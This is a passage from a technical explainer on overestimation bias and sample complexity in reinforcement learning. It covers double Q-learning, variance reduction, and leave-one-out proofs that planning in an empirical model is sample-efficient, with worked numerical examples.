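| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The double estimator is better than the ordinary maximum when the actions are tied and much worse when the gap between them is 1.9. At that gap, the ordinary maximum is almost unbiased, but the double estimator still uses the wrong action's value a quarter of the time.

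Double Q-learning applies the idea with two tables. For each transition, a coin toss decides which table to update. To update table A, the algorithm finds the action with the highest entry in A for the next state, but uses table B's entry for that action in the target. The algorithm updates the two tables from different transitions, but they are not fully independent, because earlier updates to each used values from the other. The proof above assumes independent estimates, so it applies only approximately to the tables.

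Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the two methods on a small example. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the episode with a normally distributed reward of mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going right is therefore better on average. The learner picks an action at random 10% of the time, so it would go left in 5% of episodes even if its values were correct.

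Suppose B has ten actions, all entries start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one try of each action, the highest entry for B averages 0.1 × (1.54 − 0.1) = 0.144, although the true value is −0.1. In the textbook's curves, Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, and its share of left moves then falls slowly but stays clearly above 5%. With double Q-learning, the share starts near one half and falls towards 5% much sooner. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeats the experiment and finds that double Q-learning also stays slightly above 5% after converging.

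The result depends on the sign of B's mean reward. If the mean were +0.1, going left would be correct, and overestimating B would help the learner discover this sooner. A method that underestimated B could keep avoiding it.

### The cost in samples

The overestimation also affects how much data Q-learning needs. Li and colleagues study the setting in which every update draws a fresh next state for each state and action. With only one action, there is nothing to select, and Q-learning reduces to temporal-difference learning, which evaluates a fixed policy. They prove that it then estimates all values to within ε from on the order of S/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in total, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With two or more actions, plain Q-learning needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples.

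The sample size in the Q-learning guarantee grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by sixteen, instead of eight under a third power. At an effective horizon of 100, the extra factor is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Planning in an empirical model avoids this factor. Earlier guarantees for Q-learning were weaker. Most had a fifth power of the horizon, and a 2003 bound by Even-Dar and Mansour for the learning rate 1/t had a factor of 2^{1/(1−γ)}, which is about 10³⁰ at a horizon of 100. Wainwright had suggested the fourth power in 2019 from numerical experiments.

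Li and colleagues prove that the fourth power is unavoidable for plain Q-learning by constructing an MDP with four states. Two of the states are working machines like the one in the first section, which earns 1 each day until it breaks down. One machine has two start buttons that do exactly the same thing, and the other has one button but is otherwise identical. The third state earns 1 every day forever, and the fourth, for broken machines, earns nothing. A working machine runs for another day with probability (4γ−1)/(3γ), or about 0.96 for γ = 0.9, which makes its value three quarters of the largest possible value.

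Chen and colleagues give the proof for constant learning rates in three cases. If the rate is too low, the estimate for the one-button machine is still far below its true value after T updates, because the table starts at zero. If the rate is too high, that estimate fluctuates too much. For rates in between, the proof uses the two buttons. Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the weighted sums of past sampling noise in their entries. Both have mean zero, but

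max(ξ₁, ξ₂) = (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/2 + |ξ₁ − ξ₂|/2,

so the maximum has a mean of E|ξ₁ − ξ₂|/2, which is positive. Up to logarithmic factors, this mean is at least on the order of 1/((1−γ)√T). Each update passes the bias on to later ones, which multiplies it by roughly the effective horizon, just as 0.54 grew to 5.4. The overestimate is then on the order of 1/((1−γ)²√T), and it does not fall below ε until T reaches about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

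With one button, noise also passes from update to update, but positive and negative errors partly cancel. This makes the error smaller by a factor of √(1−γ), which explains the third power. The state that gives a reward of 1 forever tests whether the low starting values hide the overestimate. If they did, the estimate for that state would be too low.

The lower bound is on the number of samples Q-learning needs to estimate the values accurately. Both buttons do the same thing, so every policy in this example is optimal and regret is zero even while the estimated values are far too high. The result therefore does not show that Q-learning needs that many samples to find a good policy. It also covers only plain Q-learning with a table that starts at zero and a learning rate that is either constant or of the form 1/(1 + c(1−γ)t).

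Underestimation is a smaller problem for plain Q-learning. Chen and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical learner that uses the same samples but always uses π*'s action in its targets. That learner's values cannot exceed Q-learning's, because Q-learning takes the maximum. Q-learning therefore underestimates by at most the error of evaluating a fixed policy, which follows the better, third-power rate.

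The proof that the fourth power is sufficient handles the dependence with two comparison tables, Q⁺ and Q⁻. These solve slightly altered Bellman equations, one with more favourable transition probabilities and a small bonus, the other with less favourable ones and a small penalty. Both tables depend only on the true MDP, so the sampling noise that multiplies their values has mean zero and a variance that can be used in Freedman's inequality. The alterations are just large enough to offset this noise. With high probability, the learned table then stays between the two fixed ones, apart from an error that decays as learning continues.

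### Reducing the noise before the maximum

Variance reduction recovers the third power by making the stored errors smaller. Wainwright's version, from 2019, divides learning into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm freezes a copy of the table, Q̄, and uses a large batch of samples to estimate its average target. Each later update then uses

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] − [r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)] + (average target for Q̄ from the batch).

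Both brackets contain the same sampled next state, so most of the sampling noise cancels. If the two tables differ by at most 0.5 everywhere, the noise left in the difference cannot exceed 1, even if the values range up to 100. The maximum still selects positive errors, but they are smaller. As learning proceeds, the algorithm replaces the frozen table with more accurate ones.

Wainwright's method reaches the optimal rate for any target accuracy ε up to 1. Chen and colleagues point out that no known model-free method is optimal when ε is much larger than 1, the case with the least data. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether double Q-learning could be proven to need fewer samples than plain Q-learning. Removing the upward bias does not settle that question, because splitting the data makes each table noisier.

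### Deep networks and the risk of underestimation

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the action values instead. Deep Q-networks (DQN) compute targets with a second network, a copy of the first that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. Double DQN, from van Hasselt and colleagues' 2015 paper, selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with this older copy. This only partly separates selection from evaluation, because the two networks share most of their errors.

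In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured how much overestimation remains by comparing predicted values with the rewards the learned policy earned in 57 Atari games. Double DQN's predictions were too high in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their method, DDQL, trains two sets of value estimates on separate batches of data and uses each set to evaluate the actions selected by the other. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced overestimation in 42 games and achieved better overall learning performance in 47. Its typical score, measured relative to human players, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

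Nagarajan and colleagues then made the two sets of estimates more independent. In standard DDQL, the two sets share all layers of the network except the last. Two separate networks often underestimated the values, and their typical score was 23% above Double DQN's, a smaller gain than with shared layers. In tests on 11 games, storing the training data for the two sets separately brought standard DDQL's average bias closer to zero, but its scores fell slightly. Combining separate data with separate networks lowered performance substantially. These changes also leave each network with less to learn from, so the experiments do not show that underestimation caused the lower scores.

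Other methods use several estimates to adjust the bias. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews several, including Averaged Q-learning and Maxmin Q-learning. Averaged Q-learning averages several tables before taking the maximum. Maxmin Q-learning takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then the highest of these across actions. In Thrun and Schwartz's example with four actions, Maxmin has the following bias in a single update if the tables have independent errors of the same size.

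| Number of tables | Average error of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.54 |
| 2 | +0.17 |
| 3 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.21 |

Three tables nearly remove the bias here, but the best number of tables depends on how many actions there are, how far apart their values are and how correlated the tables' errors are. Clipped double Q-learning, which is common in methods for tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, uses the lower of two estimates for the selected action. This can lower the target even when the first estimate was not too high.

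A single setting may not suit every state. In Döring and colleagues' example, the start state has a third option, going down. Going left is best, but overestimating the right side can make the learner go right, and underestimating the left side can make it go down. Plain and double Q-learning can therefore both fail on the same problem.

Döring and colleagues' method, ADDQ, varies the correction for overestimation by state and action. It learns a distribution of total rewards for each action, not just the mean, and relies more on double Q-learning where the variance is high compared with that of the other actions in the same state. As in the biomarker example, the sample mean and variance of normal data are independent, so ADDQ can use the same data to select an action and to judge how noisy its estimate is. Döring and colleagues prove that the method converges when it stores its estimates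 in a table.

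## Planning in a model estimated from samples: where the usual proof fails

Instead of using Q-learning, a learner can first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan as if the estimates were correct. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) point out in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that this can save data, because the learner can run any number of Bellman updates without drawing new samples. But every update reuses the same sampling errors, and the final policy is the one with the highest estimated value given those errors.

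Theorists usually study this problem with a simulator, also called a generative model, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 1999. The learner names any state s and action a, and the simulator draws a next state from P(· | s, a), independently of all earlier draws. The rewards are known. Such simulators exist for driving, robotics and games. They also let theorists set aside the separate problem that a learner gathering its own data must first reach the states it wants to learn about.

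The learner draws N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, or NSA samples in total. The observed frequencies P̂(s′ | s, a) and the known rewards form the empirical model. The learner adopts the policy π̂ that is optimal in this model. It can find π̂ by value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update with P̂ in place of P until the values converge. Since π̂ is optimal in the empirical model, its values there, V̂(π̂), equal the optimal values V̂*.

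The estimated model can be very crude. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, 100 samples per state-action pair give one sample for every ten of the S²A transition probabilities. Planning can still work, because a policy's value depends on these probabilities only through averages over next states, which are much easier to estimate than the individual probabilities.

### A two-state example

The machine from the first section runs again the next day with probability 0.9 and has a true value of 5.26 when γ = 0.9. This time the learner has only 10 observed transitions from the running state.

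| Transitions in which the machine kept running | Probability | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 10.00 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 5.26 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 3.57 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 2.70 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.013 | 2.17 or less |

The estimated value averages 6.40, which is 1.14 too high, although the observed frequency is unbiased and the learner has chosen nothing. In more than a third of datasets the machine never breaks down, and the empirical model then treats it as if it would run forever. Datasets with too many breakdowns lower the estimate by much less. For large N this bias is approximately

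γ²p(1−p) / ((1−γp)³N),

where p is the probability of running again. That is 10.6/N here, or 1.06 for N = 10. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived closed-form approximations of this kind for general MDPs and tested them on the mailing and purchase records of a mail-order catalogue firm.

When the machine has two identical start buttons, as in the Q-learning example, and the learner draws 10 transitions for each, planning selects the button with fewer breakdowns in its sample. In 58% of datasets, at least one button shows no breakdowns. The estimated value averages 7.87, which overstates the true value by 2.61. Of this, 1.14 comes from the curvature of the value formula and 1.47 from selection.

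| Samples per button | Bias from curvature | Bias from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The curvature bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/N and the selection bias in proportion to 1/√N, so selection dominates in large samples.

The two biases can have opposite signs. Suppose the running state earns nothing and the broken state earns 1 every day forever. The true value from the running state is then 10 − 5.26 = 4.74. For one button, the estimate averages 3.60, so the curvature bias is now −1.14. Choosing whichever of two identical buttons has the higher estimate still adds 1.47, which brings the average to 5.07.

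Choosing between identical buttons cannot cause regret. If the second button instead keeps the original machine running with probability 0.8, its value is 3.57. With 10 samples per button and ties broken by a coin flip, the learner picks this worse button 27% of the time. The estimated value of the learner's chosen policy averages 6.95, but the true value averages 4.80, and the learner's average regret is 0.46.

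### The error identity

For larger problems it helps to write the error of the learned policy in matrix form. Let P_π̂ be the S-by-S matrix whose row for state s gives the true probabilities of the next state under π̂'s action, P̂_π̂ the matrix of observed frequencies for the same actions, and r_π̂ the list of rewards. The true and estimated values satisfy

V(π̂) = r_π̂ + γP_π̂V(π̂) and V̂* = r_π̂ + γP̂_π̂V̂*.

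Subtract the first equation from the second, then add and subtract γP_π̂V̂*:

V̂* − V(π̂) = γ(P̂_π̂ − P_π̂)V̂* + γP_π̂(V̂* − V(π̂)).

Moving the last term to the left and solving gives

V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) = γ(I − γP_π̂)⁻¹(P̂_π̂ − P_π̂)V̂*.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π̂ + γ²P_π̂² + …, so its entries count how often π̂ visits each state, with later visits discounted. The terms to its right give the error that the wrong frequencies cause in a one-step prediction of V̂*, and multiplying by the inverse adds up these errors over all the states that the policy goes on to visit.

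The same samples enter this formula in three places. They determine the frequencies in P̂_π̂ and therefore V̂*, which solves a Bellman equation containing those frequencies. They also determine π̂, which determines the rows of the two matrices that appear and how often the policy visits each state.

For the machine, the identity reduces to 4.74 × (p̂ − p) × V̂, where p̂ is the observed frequency for the button in use. With a single button, p̂ − p averages to zero, but V̂ rises with p̂. Their covariance is 0.24, and multiplying it by 4.74 gives the curvature bias of 1.14. With two buttons, p̂ − p for the selected button averages +0.05 instead of zero. So the mean-zero argument fails here even for a policy fixed in advance, and selection makes the failure worse.

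### What Bernstein's inequality requires

A bound on the learned policy's error has to control the prediction errors (P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})V̂*, where P_{s,a} is the row of probabilities for one state and action. Bernstein's inequality does this for a fixed function f with values between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|(P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})f| ≤ √(2Var(f)log(2/δ)/N) + 2B log(2/δ)/(3N),

where Var(f) is the variance of f at the next state. The proof treats f(s′₁), …, f(s′_N) as N independent draws whose mean is the true average of f. If f is V̂*, they are nothing of the kind. Replacing one sampled next state changes P̂, which changes V̂* and so can change all N numbers at once.

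The dependence of π̂ on the data is much easier to handle. For any π̂, the entries of (I − γP_π̂)⁻¹ are nonnegative and each row sums to 1/(1−γ). The error of the learned policy is therefore at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest prediction error over all state-action pairs. A union bound over these SA pairs covers every action that π̂ could select and contributes only a logarithm, ln(SA), which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. This still leaves the dependence between V̂* and the samples it multiplies.

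### The fewest samples any method needs

The machine also shows the best a repair can achieve. With the breakdown probability that Azar and colleagues use, (1−γ)/(3γ), which is 0.34% a day for γ = 0.99, the machine's value is 75. The observed frequency has a typical error of 0.058/√N, and near the true probability a small error in the frequency causes an error 5,569 times as large in the value. The typical error in the value is therefore about 323/√N, and reducing it to 1 takes about 104,000 samples. Doubling the effective horizon makes the value four times as sensitive to errors in the frequency and reduces the typical frequency error by a factor of √2. The typical error in the value therefore grows by a factor of 2√2, so the same accuracy takes eight times as many samples.

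This is the third power of the horizon in the benchmark SA/((1−γ)³ε²). Azar and colleagues presented a lower bound of this order for estimating the optimal action values. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) report gaps in the proof of that bound and give a new lower bound of the same order for finding a near-optimal policy. The new bound applies when the learner fixes the number of samples per state-action pair in advance.

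### A union bound over all policies

The most direct repair is to prove that V̂(π) is close to V(π) for every policy at once, so that it no longer matters which one the data select. For one fixed policy, *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee with N of the order

log(S log(e/(1−γ))/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

A union bound over the Aˢ deterministic policies replaces δ with δ/Aˢ, which adds S log A to the logarithm. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, an effective horizon of 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm rises from about 12 to about 2,314. The method then needs roughly 200 times as many samples, and the total grows as S²A instead of SA.

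The union bound requires this many samples because it treats the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies as if the estimate for each could fail separately. The estimates are all functions of the same 10,000 rows of observed frequencies. Two policies that differ in one state share every other row, so an accurate estimate for one usually means an accurate estimate for the other. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) notes that a naive argument of this kind needs samples in proportion to S² but does not restrict the planning method.

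### Fresh samples for every planning step

Another repair changes the algorithm. Suppose that value iteration draws a new batch of m samples per pair before each update, and write P̂_k for the frequencies in batch k:

V_k(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ(P̂_kV_{k−1})(s, a)].

V_{k−1} depends only on earlier batches, so it is independent of batch k and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Each update then adds an error e of about 1/((1−γ)√m), up to logarithmic factors.

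The total cost follows from three further steps. Each update shrinks the old error by the factor γ, so the errors accumulate to at most e/(1−γ). The learner then acts on the final values, and a policy that is greedy for values with an error η can lose up to 2η/(1−γ). Regret below ε therefore requires e to be about (1−γ)²ε, or m of the order 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²). Finally, value iteration takes about 1/(1−γ) updates, and each needs its own batch. The total is of the order

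SA / ((1−γ)⁷ε²).

Agarwal and colleagues list the same seventh power for phased Q-learning, a method of this type published by Kearns and Singh in 1999. At an effective horizon of 100, the seventh power is a hundred million times the benchmark's third power. Variance reduction, described in the previous section, recovers the third power for small ε. But the learner then has to sample according to the algorithm's steps, whereas an empirical model can be used with any planner.

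Fresh samples for each step require no extra data when each task lasts H steps and the transition probabilities differ from step to step, because the learner needs separate samples for each step anyway. Planning works backwards from the end, so the values for step h + 1 depend only on samples from step h + 1 onward and are independent of the samples for step h. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier* proves that ordinary planning in the empirical model is near-optimal in this setting, with a total on the order of SAH⁴/ε² samples. If the probabilities are the same at every step, however, keeping the samples separate wastes most of the data. The discounted problem has this form, since one set of frequencies serves every step.

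### Replacing the learned values with fixed ones

The true optimal values V* do not depend on the data, so Bernstein's inequality applies to (P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})V*. If V̂* is close to V*, a natural step is to substitute V̂* = V* + (V̂* − V*) into the error identity. This gives a main term with the fixed function V*, plus the term (P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})(V̂* − V*), which is a product of two small errors and should be negligible once N is large.

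Even for the machine with two identical buttons, the argument works only if N is large enough. With 10 samples per button, the product of errors, which is supposed to be negligible, averages 1.36, while the main term averages 1.25. With 100 samples per button, the product averages 0.12 and the main term 0.42.

For the estimated value alone, the replacement works without any remainder. Taking a maximum over actions never enlarges the difference between two value functions, so the Bellman equations for V̂* and V* give

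‖V̂* − V*‖ ≤ γ‖(P̂ − P)V*‖ + γ‖V̂* − V*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry. Solving for the left-hand side bounds the error by γ/(1−γ) times a quantity that contains only V*. In the terms of Berman and colleagues, this controls the global winner's curse, the gap between the winning estimate and the best policy's true value. It says nothing yet about the true value of π̂. One can get from accurate values to a good policy through the greedy-policy bound, but the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in the error raises the third power of the horizon in the sample size to a fifth.

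Azar and colleagues avoided that loss by returning to the error of π̂ itself. They used a twin of the identity, in which the frequencies appear in the inverse matrix and the true value of the learned policy appears on the right:

V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) = γ(I − γP̂_π̂)⁻¹(P̂_π̂ − P_π̂)V(π̂).

They then split V(π̂) into V* and V(π̂) − V*.

The part with V* gives the right power of the horizon, thanks to an argument about variance. A crude bound would assume that the value of the next state varies by up to 1/(1−γ) at every step, and would add this up over 1/(1−γ) discounted steps. That gives (1−γ)⁻², or 10,000 at a horizon of 100. But the total reward of a whole run lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1−γ)². Azar and colleagues show that this variance obeys its own Bellman equation, in which the one-step variances play the part of rewards. Large uncertainty at some steps therefore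 has to be balanced by small uncertainty at others. Jensen's inequality, or the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then bounds the sum of the one-step standard deviations by about √2(1−γ)⁻¹·⁵, or 1,414. Squaring this to get a sample size gives the third power. (The variance argument needs the value function of the same policy that generates the visits, so using V* adds further error terms, which shrink faster than the main one.)

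### Where the burn-in comes from

The other part of the split contains (P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})(V* − V(π̂)). Here V* − V(π̂) is the regret from each starting state, and it depends on the data, so Bernstein's inequality is again unavailable. Azar and colleagues use a bound that holds for every function at once:

|(P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})(V* − V(π̂))| ≤ ‖P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a}‖₁ × R.

R is the largest regret over all starting states, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors in the row's S probabilities. That sum is at most about √(2S log(2/δ)/N) with high probability.

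Because of the factor S, this argument needs many samples. Suppose 1,000 next states are equally likely and the learner draws 1,000 samples. About 37% of the states never appear, and the absolute errors in the frequencies add up to about 0.74. The Hoeffding bound in the first section, for a function between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand, was 0.043. The larger figure allows for a function that is high on exactly the states that the sample overrepresents. Regret is unlikely to have that pattern, but the proof cannot rule it out because the regret comes from the same sample.

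Combining this bound with the decomposition of regret from the first section gives

R ≤ M + [γ/(1−γ)] × √(2S log(4SA/δ)/N) × R.

M collects the terms that contain only fixed functions, and it falls at the optimal rate, √(1/((1−γ)³N)) up to logarithms. Regret appears on both sides. If the factor in front of R on the right is at most 1/2, then R ≤ 2M, and the learned policy has the optimal rate up to a constant. If the factor is 1 or more, the inequality holds for any regret whatsoever and is useless. Azar and colleagues therefore require

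N ≥ 8γ²S log(4SA/δ)/(1−γ)²

for each pair. Multiplying by SA gives the burn-in of about S²A/(1−γ)² samples in total. One factor of S comes from the number of states to sample, and the other from the need to estimate whole rows of probabilities. The square of the horizon appears because the total error in a row must be below about (1−γ)/2, or 0.005 at a horizon of 100.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 100 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 1.1 billion samples per state-action pair, or 11 trillion in total. At 266 million per pair, the factor in front of R is still 1, so the proof gives no information about regret.

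The next table compares the three repairs in this example for different amounts of allowed regret, leaving out constants and logarithms. Values range up to 100.

| Allowed regret ε | Benchmark | Union bound | Fresh samples | Replacement by V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ |
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |

The argument that substitutes V* matches the benchmark only when ε is below about √(1/((1−γ)S)), which is 0.32 here. At a target regret of 10, this sharper argument has no advantage over the union bound, because its burn-in alone requires as many samples as the union bound does. For coarser targets, the union bound requires fewer samples.

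As the first section described, later proofs lowered this burn-in with essentially the same planning procedure. Agarwal and colleagues did so by making one state at a time absorbing, which removes that state's data from the values. Zurek and Chen have since proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of planning in the unmodified empirical model is at most

37√(log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³N)),

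with no minimum sample size.

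## Planning in an estimated model: restoring independence by leaving out one state's data

Azar and colleagues' proof needs a large burn-in because it bounds the sampling error for every possible function of the next state at once. Such a broad bound is mostly unnecessary, because the samples from any one state s have very little effect on V̂*, the optimal values in the empirical model. To bound the errors in the samples from s, leave-one-out analysis therefore compares V̂* with the optimal values in a near-copy of the model that does not use those samples.

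The technique comes from high-dimensional statistics, where researchers use it on problems such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix or ranking items from pairwise comparisons. Chen and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues with bringing it to MDPs in 2019. Unlike in sample splitting, the learner plans with all its samples, and the copies that leave out one state's data exist only in the proof.

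### How one state's samples reach the other states

Suppose the machine from the earlier examples can also start in a warehouse, where it earns nothing, and that it is always running the next day. With γ = 0.9, the warehouse is worth 0.9 times the value of the running state. Transitions observed from the running state affect the warehouse's estimated value only by changing the running state's estimated value, so anyone who knows that estimate can calculate the warehouse's without seeing the transitions.

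The same is true of every MDP in which each state has its own samples. The values V̂* solve one Bellman equation per state,

V̂*(s′) = max over a of [r(s′, a) + γP̂_{s′,a}V̂*],

and the samples from s appear only in the equation for s itself. In the other S − 1 equations, s is just a possible next state with the value V̂*(s).

Agarwal and colleagues use this observation to build a modified copy of the estimated MDP. In this copy, for a number u between 0 and 1/(1−γ), every action in s leads back to s with reward (1−γ)u, while all other states keep their rewards and observed frequencies. This makes s absorbing, meaning that the process can never leave it. The discounted rewards from s sum to (1−γ)u × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = u, so s has value exactly u under any policy. V̂*_{s,u} denotes the optimal values in the modified MDP.

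If u is fixed before the data arrive, the copy does not depend on the samples from s. V̂*_{s,u} is then independent of the observed frequencies P̂_{s,a} for every action a, so Bernstein's inequality applies to the prediction error (P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})V̂*_{s,u}.

If u equals V̂*(s), the copy has the same optimal values as the empirical model, because V̂* solves the copy's Bellman equations and the Bellman equations of a discounted MDP have only one solution. With V̂* inserted, the right-hand side at s is (1−γ)V̂*(s) + γV̂*(s) = V̂*(s), and the equations for the other states have not changed. For example, if the machine kept running in 9 of 10 observed transitions, its estimated value is 5.26. In the copy, it yields a reward of 0.526 a day forever, which is also worth 5.26, and the warehouse is worth 4.74 in both models.

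A fixed u gives independence from the samples from s but the wrong values. Setting u = V̂*(s) gives the right values, but this u depends on those samples, so neither choice is enough alone.

### A grid for the remaining number

The solution is to list candidates for u in advance. Chen and colleagues use N + 1 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1/(1−γ), where N is the number of samples per state-action pair. The spacing is g = 1/(N(1−γ)), so wherever V̂*(s) falls in this range, some candidate u₀ lies within g of it.

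For the machine with 10 observed transitions, the grid consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The four highest estimated values in the previous section's table are 10, 5.26, 3.57 and 2.70, and their nearest grid points are 10, 5, 4 and 3.

Rounding u to a grid point changes the values very little. Two copies with different u have the same transition probabilities, and their rewards differ only at s, by (1−γ) times the difference in u. Over a discounted run, this adds up to at most the difference in u, so no state's optimal value can change by more than u does. Rounding 5.26 down to 5 lowers the warehouse's value from 4.74 to 4.5.

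The proof can now treat V̂* almost as if it were independent of the samples. It first applies Bernstein's inequality to each grid point u separately:

|(P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})V̂*_{s,u}| ≤ √(β/N) × √Var(V̂*_{s,u}) + β/(3N(1−γ)).

A union bound makes this hold for all SA state-action pairs and all N + 1 grid points together. Chen and colleagues use β = 2 log(16SAN/((1−γ)δ)) for this purpose. Since the inequality holds at every grid point, the proof may pick u₀ after seeing the data. Replacing V̂*_{s,u₀} with V̂* changes the prediction error by at most 2g and the standard deviation by at most g, which leads to

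|(P̂_{s,a} − P_{s,a})V̂*| ≤ √(β/N) × √Var(V̂*) + 2β/(N(1−γ)).

This is Bernstein's inequality for a function fixed in advance, except for a larger logarithm and a larger constant in the last term. The spacing g is small enough that the last term covers the rounding error.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, an effective horizon of 100, δ = 0.05 and a million samples per state-action pair, the union bound covers about ten billion inequalities, but the logarithm in β is only 33. The copies let the proof use a grid for one number at a time, with N + 1 candidate values, and the logarithm of N + 1 is 13.8. Without them, the grid would have to cover all possible value functions. N + 1 candidate values at each of the 1,000 states would give (N+1)¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, and the logarithm of that number is 13,816. The required sample size is proportional to the logarithm, so this larger grid would bring back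 the factor of S.

### The first threshold, SA/(1−γ)²

The error identity from the previous section sums these one-step prediction errors over the states that the learned policy π̂ visits. To get the third power of the horizon, the proof must also bound the sum of the standard deviations √Var(V̂*) tightly. The variance argument of Azar and colleagues gives such a bound when the value function and the visits come from the same policy in the same model. Here the visits follow the true transition probabilities, but V̂* is the value of π̂ in the empirical model.

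Agarwal and colleagues replace V̂* with the true value V(π̂) inside the variance and add a term for the difference. That difference is the estimation error they are trying to bound. If x is its largest size over all starting states, their inequality has the form

x ≤ m + αx, with α = [γ/(1−γ)] × √(8 log(8SA/((1−γ)δ))/N).

The term m has the optimal rate once N is large enough. If α is below 1, then x is at most m/(1−α). Up to logarithms, α is below 1 when N exceeds 1/(1−γ)², so the burn-in is SA/(1−γ)² samples in total.

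Azar and colleagues' inequality has the same form, but its factor also grows with the number of states. In the example with 1,000 states, that factor falls to 1 at 266 million samples per pair, whereas α falls to 1 at about 1.5 million.

Agarwal and colleagues used a smaller grid than Chen and colleagues did in their later version. They placed 1/(1−γ)² points, or 10,000 at a horizon of 100, in an interval around the true optimal value V*(s), which does not depend on the data. A simple Hoeffding bound shows that V̂*(s) is very likely to fall in this interval.

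The guarantee holds for any planning algorithm, including one that stops early. If the planner's policy is worse than the best policy in the empirical model by e, the bound on regret rises by 9e/(1−γ). At a horizon 1/(1−γ) of 100, a planning error of 0.001 adds 0.9 to the bound.

### Making the policy independent instead of the values

In 2020, *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* lowered the threshold to SA/(1−γ) by using the copies differently. It first improves the analysis of a policy fixed in advance. The error in such a policy's estimated value contains an inverse matrix built from the observed frequencies. The proof replaces this matrix with the one for the true probabilities, leaving a smaller error of the same kind, and repeats the step on that error. About log(1/(1−γ)) rounds are enough, or roughly five at a horizon of 100. The bound is optimal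 once N exceeds 1/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors.

This argument applies Bernstein's inequality to functions that depend only on the true MDP and the policy. It therefore extends to π̂ if, for each state-action pair, π̂ is certain to be on a list of policies built without that pair's samples. To build each list, the paper makes copies of the estimated model that leave out the data for one pair (s, a). In these copies, taking a in s always leads back to s, while the other actions in s keep their observed frequencies. The list contains an optimal policy for each value of the payment on the grid.

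Although optimal values change gradually with the payment, a tiny change in the payment can switch the optimal policy between two nearly tied actions. There may then be no grid point that reproduces π̂ exactly. Ties are common in small samples. For the machine with two identical start buttons and 10 samples per button, the two observed frequencies are equal in 31% of datasets.

The paper breaks ties by adding a small random amount to every reward before planning, which requires no new samples. Each amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and ξ, where ξ is (1−γ)ε/(S⁵A⁵) up to a constant, and ε is the allowed regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the best action in every state then exceeds that of any other action by at least ξδ(1−γ)/(3SA²).

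In the example with ε = 1 and the constant set to 1, ξ is 10⁻²² and the guaranteed lead is about 10⁻³¹. A grid fine enough to preserve π̂ has around 5 × 10³⁵ points, but the logarithm of that number is only 82. The fifth powers illustrate how small the perturbation can be, but the guarantee would still hold with first powers, which would make ξ one millionth.

A second algorithm in the same paper draws one small random margin instead of changing the rewards. In each state, it takes the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within that margin of the best. Small changes in the estimates then rarely change the policy, even if two actions are exactly tied.

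### Removing the random perturbation

Both of those algorithms differ slightly from plain planning, so it was unclear whether plain planning needed more data or was just harder to analyse. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, proved that the perturbation is unnecessary. They combined absorbing copies with a recursive expansion of the error to obtain the optimal rate for plain planning over the full range of sample sizes. Their bound contains the cube of a logarithm instead of its first power, which multiplies the required sample size by about 940 in the running example.

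Chen and colleagues (2026) give a shorter argument that needs only one logarithm. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they make the values independent, not the policy, so ties do not matter. The difference is in how they handle the variance. They do not replace V̂* with V(π̂), but use the Bellman equation that V̂* itself satisfies,

γP_π̂V̂* = V̂* − r_π̂ − γ(P̂_π̂ − P_π̂)V̂*,

to rewrite the variance in terms of V̂*, the rewards and the one-step prediction errors.

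Let y be the total size of these errors over the states that π̂ visits, discounted and taken at the worst starting state. The estimation error of π̂ cannot exceed y. Adding up the rewritten variances over the same visits gives

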